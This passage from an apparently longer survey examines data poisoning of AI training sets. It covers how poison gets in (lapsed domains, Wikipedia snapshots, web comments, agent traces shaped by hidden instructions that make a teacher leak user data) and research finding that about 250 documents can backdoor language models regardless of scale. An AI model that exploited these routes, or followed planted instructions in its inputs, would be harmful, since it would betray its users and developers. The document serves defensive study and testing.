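In the tests described so far, the tester puts the poison directly into the training set. PoisonForge mixes ten poison samples with 1,000 ordinary ones, and the CIFAR-10 benchmark lets an attacker alter 500 of 50,000 images. A real attacker first has to get the samples into the data. For a language model trained on the web, that means putting text on a page where a crawler, a program that copies web pages, will find it. The text must then remain after software reduces the page to plain text, and the page must pass the developer's filters. If poison almost never reaches the training set, the attack poses little danger, even if it would always work once the poison was there.

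Some researchers therefore want testers to measure the inclusion probability as well as the attack success rate. Testers can multiply the inclusion probability by the number of attempts to get the expected number of poison samples, then measure in a laboratory experiment how that many samples affect a model.

### Openings in web-scale datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into large public datasets. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed this was possible and studied the effects of the poisoning.

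Many image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files. Instead, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later, when the content at an address may have changed. Website owners only lease their domain names, and if they stop paying, someone else can register the name and serve different images at the listed addresses. Most of these datasets gave users no way to check that an image they downloaded was the one the maintainer saw.

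Carlini and colleagues looked up the price of lapsed domains and estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000. Lapsed domains generally held a larger share of the images in older datasets. They held 6.48% of those in PubFig, a face dataset from 2010, and 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. The COYO-700M list took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of the images for under $1,000.

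This matters only if people still download the images. To find out, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with an error message, so nobody received poisoned images.

They also tested what such an attacker could achieve. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. They left the captions alone and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong class 60% of the time, though this figure is rough because it comes from ten target classes and one kind of model. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. This experiment is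 much closer to a test of the whole pipeline than the standard benchmarks are, because it sets the attacker's budget in money and limits the poison to images on domains that budget could buy.

Other datasets are snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia on a known schedule. If an editor reverses a malicious change an hour after the copy is made, the change stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of edit history that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. This is the chance of inclusion with one attempt per article. For other languages, it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The estimates ignore blocked accounts and limits on the number of edits, so the researchers did not expect anyone to poison such large shares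 of Wikipedia in practice.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to check the hashes and discard any image that did not match.

The hash check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, so anyone who downloaded the dataset and kept only the matching images would lose two-thirds of it. Website owners often resize or compress their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

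For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors check it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

### How HALFLIFE estimates inclusion

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for pretraining. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from across the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could reach this larger part by posting comments under articles and blog posts. The paper's method, HALFLIFE, follows a planted comment through each stage of data preparation. The attacker doesn't know which pages the developer will use and has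 no access to the developer's systems.

HALFLIFE divides the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after a crawler copies the page and a program extracts the plain text. The third factor is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The second and third factors apply only to pages that passed the earlier stages, so the three can be multiplied without assuming that the stages are independent.

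To estimate the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the text extraction program used for Dolma 3. The poison survived on 71.9% of the pages.

The filters also came from Dolma 3. The first set applies simple rules about blocked addresses, document length, repetition and the share of symbols. The next filter keeps only pages that a language detector classifies as English and that have at least two common English words. A third filter scores the quality of the writing and compares the score with a threshold for the page's topic. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The table applies the published pass rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

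| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The poison survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the inclusion probability is

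0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The introduction to the paper gives 0.15%, but the figures for the separate stages support the lower number.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison supposes an attacker who comments on every page in Common Crawl that has a comment section. A more useful calculation starts with the number of poisoned documents the attacker needs. They took 250 as the target, because Souly and colleagues had planted backdoors with that many. The attacker would then have to try

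250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

This many attempts would give 250 inclusions on average, so the attacker would fall short about half the time. If the pages pass or fail independently, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least 250 inclusions needs about 206,000 pages.

### What the 190,000 figure leaves out

Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker could skip them immediately. On pages that do have comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 inclusions would take roughly 6,300 comments.

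Other omissions make the attack look easier than it is. P(injectable) counts every page on which the researchers detected comments, including pages where only registered users can post. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. If the same share applies to the first sample and these pages pass filtering as often as the others, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need to try about 820,000 pages. An attacker willing to create accounts would need to try a number of pages between the two estimates.

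The researchers changed stored copies of pages rather than post on real websites, since posting could have harmed the sites or their users. They also set up their own site with WordPress, the most common publishing software in their sample, and confirmed that comments posted there appeared in the extracted text. But that site used the default settings. On a real site, a spam filter or moderator might delete the comment before a crawler arrived, and the crawler might not return to the page for months. HALFLIFE does not account for either possibility. Sampling error is small by comparison. About 4,400 pages reached the filters, so the 5.5% pass rate has a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points.

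The 250-document target comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues in which the poison documents existed only to plant a backdoor, while a 37-word comment usually shares its document with a long article. It is unknown whether 250 such comments would have the same effect. Graf and colleagues did train small models on data containing similar text and found that the models' preferences shifted, but they set the amount of poison as a share of tokens rather than deriving it from HALFLIFE.

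The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. The quality filter passed a page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poison. Graf and colleagues consider the difference insignificant. But if both figures come from all 4,400 pages, the gap is more than three standard errors, and the filters may be removing some of the poison. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly revise the poison based on the filters' results, but the survival rate did not improve significantly.

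### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do that. Advertisements would otherwise seem like an even easier route, since anyone can pay to have text shown on thousands of websites.

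They then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs the code. Most slots now had content, but about 76% displayed it in a separate frame whose text is not part of the page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but none of it was written by an advertiser. About two-thirds of these slots showed automatic suggestions from Google, and the rest contained stray program code. P(captured) is therefore close to zero, and so is the inclusion probability. A laboratory test that inserted advertising text into a training set would have measured a danger that hardly exists for data collected this way.

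Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. They planted each kind in 257 to 310 documents that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What the researchers looked for | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
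| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text but discards odd strings of characters, so it removes most backdoors that rely on such strings and leaves most targeted poisoning in place. The main experiments by Souly and colleagues used gibberish after a trigger. If a developer paraphrased everything, an attacker would have to attempt about 15 million pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 documents of that kind into the training data. For documents that make a claim about a product, the number would rise only to about 285,000. A single inclusion probability for all poison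 would hide this difference, so a tester has to measure the probability separately for each kind.

### Laboratory budgets that few attackers could afford

The case for testing the pipeline also rests on how much of the data researchers assume an attacker can poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images and found that the five largest sources together supplied 36 of the first 100 results for "dog" and 20 for "frog". An attacker who wanted a fifth of the frog pictures would therefore have to control five websites. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, poisoning a tenth of one class affects only 0.01% of all samples. Schwarzschild and colleagues considered this far below the poison rates that researchers usually tested.

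In 2021 that seemed reassuring. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues' model failed at a poison rate forty times lower, 0.00025%. Their dataset was so large that this still came to 1,000 images, and the attacks and training methods also differed. If an attacker can poison only a small share of the data, that is therefore reassuring only if someone has tested the effect of that share on the model in question.

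Federated learning is a clearer example of exaggerated danger. It keeps the training data on users' devices. A central server sends the current model to selected phones, each phone trains it a little on its own data, and the server combines the resulting changes. Google uses the method to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard. An attacker who controls some of the phones can feed them false data, or break into their software and send false changes directly to the server.

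*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares the assumptions in earlier papers on untargeted poisoning with conditions in real systems. The earlier papers typically simulated 50 to 100 devices and gave the attacker control of 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would control 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 per device.

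They argue that an attacker could realistically feed false data to at most 0.1% of the devices and take full control of at most 0.01%. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent when the server averages the changes it receives, with no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False changes from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
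| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

False data reduced accuracy by at most two points. Earlier papers claimed that a single compromised device could prevent this kind of averaging from producing a useful model. With simple defences, such as a limit on how much any one device can change the model, even an attacker who controlled 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than a point in most settings. Limiting how much data each device contributes also worked well against false data. In systems with a few dozen banks or hospitals instead of millions of phones, poisoned data had no effect even without a defence.

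The last column shows that an attacker who sends false changes from one device in 10,000 can still lower a model's accuracy by ten points if the server has no defence, although this attack corrupts the training process, not the data. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are judgements based on surveys and conversations with experts, not measurements. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them a good view of real systems but also an interest in the outcome. The study covers only untargeted poisoning, so it provides little evidence about backdoors, which need not lower average accuracy.

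### Training data that agents collect

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a web browser or a company's order system. Developers often train one by recording each step a stronger "teacher" agent takes on thousands of tasks, then training the student model to imitate these recordings, called traces. An attacker could interfere while the teacher is producing the traces, and a benchmark that inserts poison into a finished dataset does not test that stage.

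Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three routes of attack in *Malice in Agentland*. In the first, the attacker supplies poisoned traces directly, perhaps by posing as a data vendor. In the second, the attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean traces. In the third, which they call environment poisoning, the attacker controls only a web page or the output of a tool, not the developer's dataset. The teacher model follows instructions hidden there, and its misbehaviour becomes a training example for the student model.

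The backdoor was meant to make the student send confidential user information to an outside server whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured how often this happened and what share of tasks the agent completed successfully, which is the equivalent of a classifier's clean accuracy. The tasks were simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and web browsing. For environment poisoning, the shop experiment had 200 poisoned samples out of 4,000 (5%), and the browsing experiment had 1,242 out of 54,000 (2.3%).

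All three routes worked. Boisvert and colleagues report that a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make the agent leak information with over 80% success. Four guardrail models (separate models that screen for harmful behaviour) and a method that inspects the trained parameters failed to stop the leaks.

These experiments cover more of the pipeline than a standard benchmark, but they don't give an inclusion probability because the researchers chose how often the teacher would encounter the attacker's content. In practice, that depends on which sites the developer sends the teacher to. The teacher must also obey the hidden instructions, and the developer must keep the trace. Many developers might discard traces in which the task failed, so an attack would be more likely to succeed if the teacher misbehaved but still completed the task. A test in the style of HALFLIFE would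 measure each of these steps.

### Models that someone else trained

An organisation that downloads a finished model usually can't examine the training data, so it doesn't know the poison rate and can't train a matched clean baseline. The US intelligence agencies' research organisation, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop tests for this situation. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that it concentrated on finished models because buyers have so little control over how sellers train them.

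In each round of the programme, the organisers trained some clean models and some with backdoors, and competing teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The score therefore measures the detector rather than the model, unlike the tests in earlier sections. The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models.

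Two methods did best in the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works mainly on smaller models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the unwanted behaviour. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of model, and one that worked on image classifiers often failed on text and needed substantial changes. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an idea instead of a fixed phrase.

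The programme also found triggers in models that nobody had attacked. A classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and someone who discovers this can exploit it like a planted backdoor. Natural and planted triggers are about equally dangerous to a buyer. But finding a trigger does not prove that anyone poisoned the data, and a buyer without a matched clean baseline has no simple way to find out.

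Repairing a model is harder than detecting the problem. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, because some of the weakness may remain after any repair. They recommend using three measures together: checking where data and models come from, testing before use, and monitoring afterwards.

### Cases outside the laboratory

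There are few confirmed attacks beyond those on Tay, VirusTotal and Gmail's spam filter. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to poison image datasets. They searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since the dataset came out. In the 2018 dataset they found one clear match, which belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, although about 180 million of its images had changed. They could inspect only a few thousand of those domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

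The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. In February 2024 Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, reported that the network had 193 sites. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, and the organisation suggested that they might be intended for the crawlers that collect training data, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

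In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Seven of them cited the network's articles. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures in four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly in response to questions with little reliable reporting on them. The two studies used different questions and chatbots, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

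Neither study shows that the network has poisoned a model's training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and one that links to a Pravda article has probably found it that way. Effects on search and effects on training call for different tests and remedies. A page can influence answers that use live search within hours of publication, and its influence ends when the search engine drops it. An effect on training appears only in models trained after the page went up, and it remains when web search is off. With search off, a tester could put the same questions to a newer model and to an older one whose training data predate the articles. If only the newer model repeats the claims, training is a plausible cause, although the model might have learned them from other sites that carried the same story.

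### Objections

Every HALFLIFE figure depends on one crawl archive and one set of filters, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that other pipelines may give different results. The quality filter passes 47% of the pages that reach it, and a developer with a stricter threshold might let through a tenth as many. A developer who removes comments during text extraction would reduce P(captured) almost to zero for this route. That developer would still need to measure forum posts, product reviews and every other kind of page that outsiders can write on.

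The largest developers keep their crawlers and filters private, which hampers attackers but also prevents outsiders from repeating the analysis for the models that most people use. Graf and colleagues could study Dolma 3 in detail because its developers published their tools, which also makes attacks easier. A private developer could run the same test internally by adding harmless marked comments to copies of crawled pages and counting how many reach the final training set. This would cost far less than training a model, and the developer could repeat it whenever the filters change.

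Supporters of proof and of standard attacks make a more basic objection, that security shouldn't depend on poison failing to reach the training data. An inclusion probability describes a particular attacker using a known route. It doesn't cover an employee who can write to the training set directly, and an attacker facing a low probability can make more attempts. A new route may also appear after the test, as happened when developers began to train on traces that agents collect from the web. These supporters argue that testers should assume some poison gets in and measure the damage, as the benchmarks do.

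The objection is a good reason to keep the laboratory tests, but it doesn't settle how much poison they should use. The federated learning papers show how misleading an arbitrary amount can be. With an inclusion probability, a tester can at least work out what an attacker would have to do to get a given amount into the training data. Getting 250 documents in through comments on web pages would take thousands of successful posts, which an automated campaign could manage, but no realistic amount of money would get that many in through advertisements.

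## Is the attacker's budget a percentage or a number of samples?

The figure of 250 documents is a useful target for an attacker only if it stays the same as training sets grow. Researchers used to assume it would grow too, and they usually stated the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. This makes a large training set look safe, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data has to plant ten times as many documents when the developer collects ten times as much text. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead, the extra clean data gives no protection.

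Collecting more training data may even make the attack easier. Suppose someone has planted poison on 10,000 web pages, and a model acquires the backdoor if it trains on 250 of them (these numbers are invented). A developer who collects 1% of the web gets about 100 of the poisoned pages, and the attack fails. If the developer collects 5% instead, the training set includes about 500 of them and the attack succeeds, even though the poison rate is the same in both cases.

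### One percent at different sizes

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a percentage is enough to describe an attack on an image classifier. They kept the poisoned share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. Each attack otherwise kept its usual settings.

| Attack success rate (%) with 1% of images poisoned | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
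|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 76 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 88 | 76 | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 10 | 4 | 92 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 26 | 50 | 56 | 53 |

The percentage alone does not determine an attack's success. With the percentage fixed, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26% across its row, and the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. The standard errors are about seven points at most, so random variation does not explain these changes. Two papers that both report "1% poison" may therefore describe attacks of very different strength.

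This test can't show what should replace the percentage, because the poison and the clean data grew by the same factor. The clean-label backdoor seems to have needed a few hundred poison samples to work at all. But the convex polytope attack did worse with 500 poison samples than with five, so a larger count doesn't always help when the clean data grows too.

Two other series in the same paper, both using the benchmark's transfer-learning test, allow a more direct comparison. In one, the poison rate stayed at 1% while the training set grew, and in the other, the training set stayed at 2,500 images while the number of poison images grew. Three poison counts appear in both series, so we can compare attacks that use the same number of poison images but different amounts of clean data.

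| Poison images | Feature collision, 2,500 images in total | Feature collision, 1% poison | Convex polytope, 2,500 images in total | Convex polytope, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% (5,000 images) | 24% | 19% (5,000 images) |
| 100 | 59% | 23% (10,000 images) | 38% | 19% (10,000 images) |
| 250 | 93% | 14% (25,000 images) | 49% | 2% (25,000 images) |

The success rate was lower with more clean data in every row, though the gap for convex polytope with 50 poison images is within the margin of error. The last row is an extreme case because each class has only 250 images in the smaller training set, so poisoning 250 images of one class leaves no clean ones in it. But the difference is also large with 100 poison images. A fixed count describes these two attacks no better than a fixed percentage does.

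### Varying one quantity at a time

To learn whether an attack depends on the number of poison samples or their percentage, a tester needs two series of training runs. One keeps the poison fixed and varies the clean data, and the other keeps the clean data fixed and varies the poison. A simple example uses three training sets, with 100 poison samples in 10,000, 100 in 100,000, and 1,000 in 100,000. The attack success rate will be the same for the first two sets if only the number matters, and for the first and third, which are both 1% poison, if only the percentage matters.

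The poison counts have to be close to the number at which the attack starts to work. With far more poison than that, the attack will succeed at every dataset size, and the tester may conclude that the amount of clean data has no effect, although it might have mattered at a lower count.

One pass through a larger dataset also involves more parameter updates, so a change in attack success may come from the longer training rather than the clean data. To check this, the tester can train a model on the poisoned samples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture takes.

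### 250 documents in pretraining

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published an experiment of this kind on language-model pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers call this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal", after research on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. The training data ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 260 billion for the largest.

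In these runs, the ratio makes the amount of text grow with the size of the model, so Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This gave them eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poison documents, scattered at random through the text. They used three seeds for each of these 24 configurations, for a total of 72 models.

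Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute chose the gibberish backdoor for their study partly because a tester can score it during pretraining. Anthropic explains that many other backdoors, such as one that produces insecure code, can be measured reliably only after the model has been fine-tuned for the task.

The score was the increase in perplexity after the trigger. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

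perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. In Anthropic's charts, the perplexity of text that the models wrote without the trigger settled at 50 or less, while gibberish scored in the hundreds.

The threshold for a successful attack, an increase of 50, is a judgement about when text looks damaged, but the results hardly depend on it, because the runs with 100 documents never showed a rise and those with 250 or 500 ended far above the threshold. The measure averages over 300 prompts, so it doesn't show how many of them produced gibberish.

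Poison documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The table compares this amount with each model's training data. The last column gives approximate values from Anthropic's chart for the final part of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Increase in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
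| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poison rate fell by a factor of almost 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not get weaker. If the 13-billion-parameter model had needed the same share of poisoned tokens as the smallest, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

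An attack with 100 poisoned documents failed on the 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual amount of text, where those documents made up 0.0028% of tokens. An attack on the 13-billion-parameter model succeeded at 0.00016%, a rate 17 times lower.

But Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that a large model learns more from each poison document than a small one does, which could hide any weakening of the poison by extra clean data. The runs that changed the amount of text for a model of fixed size are therefore better evidence about clean data. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to rise sharply after the model had read roughly 150 to 250 poison documents, whether it was trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount, or twice as much. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the range was about 100 to 200, again with no clear dependence on the amount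 of text.

"Near-constant" is a fair description of these results, though the number is only roughly constant. With 250 poisoned documents in the usual amount of text, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, and the 600-million-parameter model only after about 75%. Souly and colleagues also tested widely spaced counts, so an attack that needed 110 documents on one model and 240 on another would have failed with 100 and succeeded with 250 on both.

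### Poison that arrives all at once

A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, the switch from English to German, and Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Souly and colleagues could resume from the halfway point instead of training from scratch. They trained for 300 more steps and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the samples.

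Runs with different poison rates had about the same attack success rate after processing the same number of poison samples, even though the runs with lower rates had trained on much more clean text by then.

The exception was that Souly and colleagues found models needed more poison samples when the batches were more heavily poisoned. Pythia updates its parameters once for each batch of 1,024 text sequences, so 512 poison samples take one update if half of each batch is poison, but five if a tenth is. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, which would make the number of updates matter as well as the number of samples.

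They expect real attacks to avoid this problem, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-sized dataset will rarely share a batch. It matters more for testers, who may feed a model the poison in one block to save computing time. Such a test can overestimate how many samples an attacker needs.

Souly and colleagues tested whether earlier clean training protects a model. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each, at the same learning rate, on batches made up entirely of poison. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 samples. The last copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the first but was no harder to poison.

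### Counts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success changed little across this range when they mixed the poison evenly into the data.

To describe the results, they had a program search for a simple formula that fitted them. With n examples in total and β poison samples, it found

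ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poison samples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed half the time, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, the attacker would need about 1,700 in the larger dataset.

The formulas are less reliable than the experiments. A backdoor that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poison samples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The formula that the program found for that model gives 32 to 37 samples, and rounding in the published version may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data could produce a different equation. But both formulas match the main experimental finding that the number of poison samples an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset.

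The learning rate had a much larger effect. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poison samples needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90 in datasets of 1,000 examples. The count is therefore nearly constant only while the training settings stay the same, so a developer can't apply it to a model trained differently.

When all the poison came at the end of fine-tuning, the amount of clean data also mattered, and fewer poison samples were enough to implant the backdoor with 1,000 total examples than with 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation but suspect that the clean training moves the model to a state in which the backdoor is harder to learn.

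A later paper, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), supports the general result for a more complex behaviour, a backdoor in an agent's tool calls. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs and found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

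The count can still change with model size. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, an attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poison samples to succeed more than 90% of the time. On the 7-billion version, 15 or fewer were enough. This favours the attacker, since developers increasingly prefer larger models. It also means that a test on a small model can overestimate the number of samples needed to attack a large one.

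### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made an attack more effective, so the number of poisoned samples is not the only thing that matters.

In their simplest example, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier for handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Then they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried it in training. The classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

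More data alone can't explain the increase, because 9,000 extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 reduced the figure slightly, to 6.2%. To raise it, the added images have to resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. In the poisoned images, a digit between 0 and 4 always appears with a patch, so either could explain the label "seven". Clean images of the same digits rule out the digit alone as the explanation. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the extra data, so the clean images affected how far the backdoor spread to other inputs.

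Clarke and colleagues instructed one copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a habit from another copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

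The number of poisoned samples was the same in both cases, while the poison rate fell from 100% to less than 5%. Training on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took still produced no German.

In the reverse experiment, the training set stayed at 30,000 lists while the share of poison varied. The German response rate was zero without poison and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. It returned to zero when all of them were, even though the number of poisoned lists had more than tripled from the peak. A tester who had checked the suspicious lists separately from the rest of the data would have called them harmless.

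Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of this effect. Let n_p be the number of poison samples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data that differs only in lacking the trigger. The share of the trait that the model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where a and c are constants that describe how strongly training keeps the model close to its original state. With the values they chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poison samples give an L of about 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely related clean samples, and 0.76 with 100,000. The poison count sets a ceiling of 0.77, however much clean data the developer adds. With only 250 poison samples, the ceiling would be 0.14.

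In this model both numbers matter, and so does the kind of clean data. That helps to reconcile the results with those of Souly and colleagues. In their experiments with harmful requests, the fine-tuning sets contained, for every poison sample, one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. These refusals could provide the contrast, while the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which hardly resemble the poison. In the experiments that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, the clean data was closely related to the poison, since it consisted of ordinary questions with English answers and no trigger. In the German experiment, general instructions did not substitute for the clean lists, and the German response rate was zero when they replaced all of them. A tester who varies the clean data should therefore vary related and unrelated examples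 separately.

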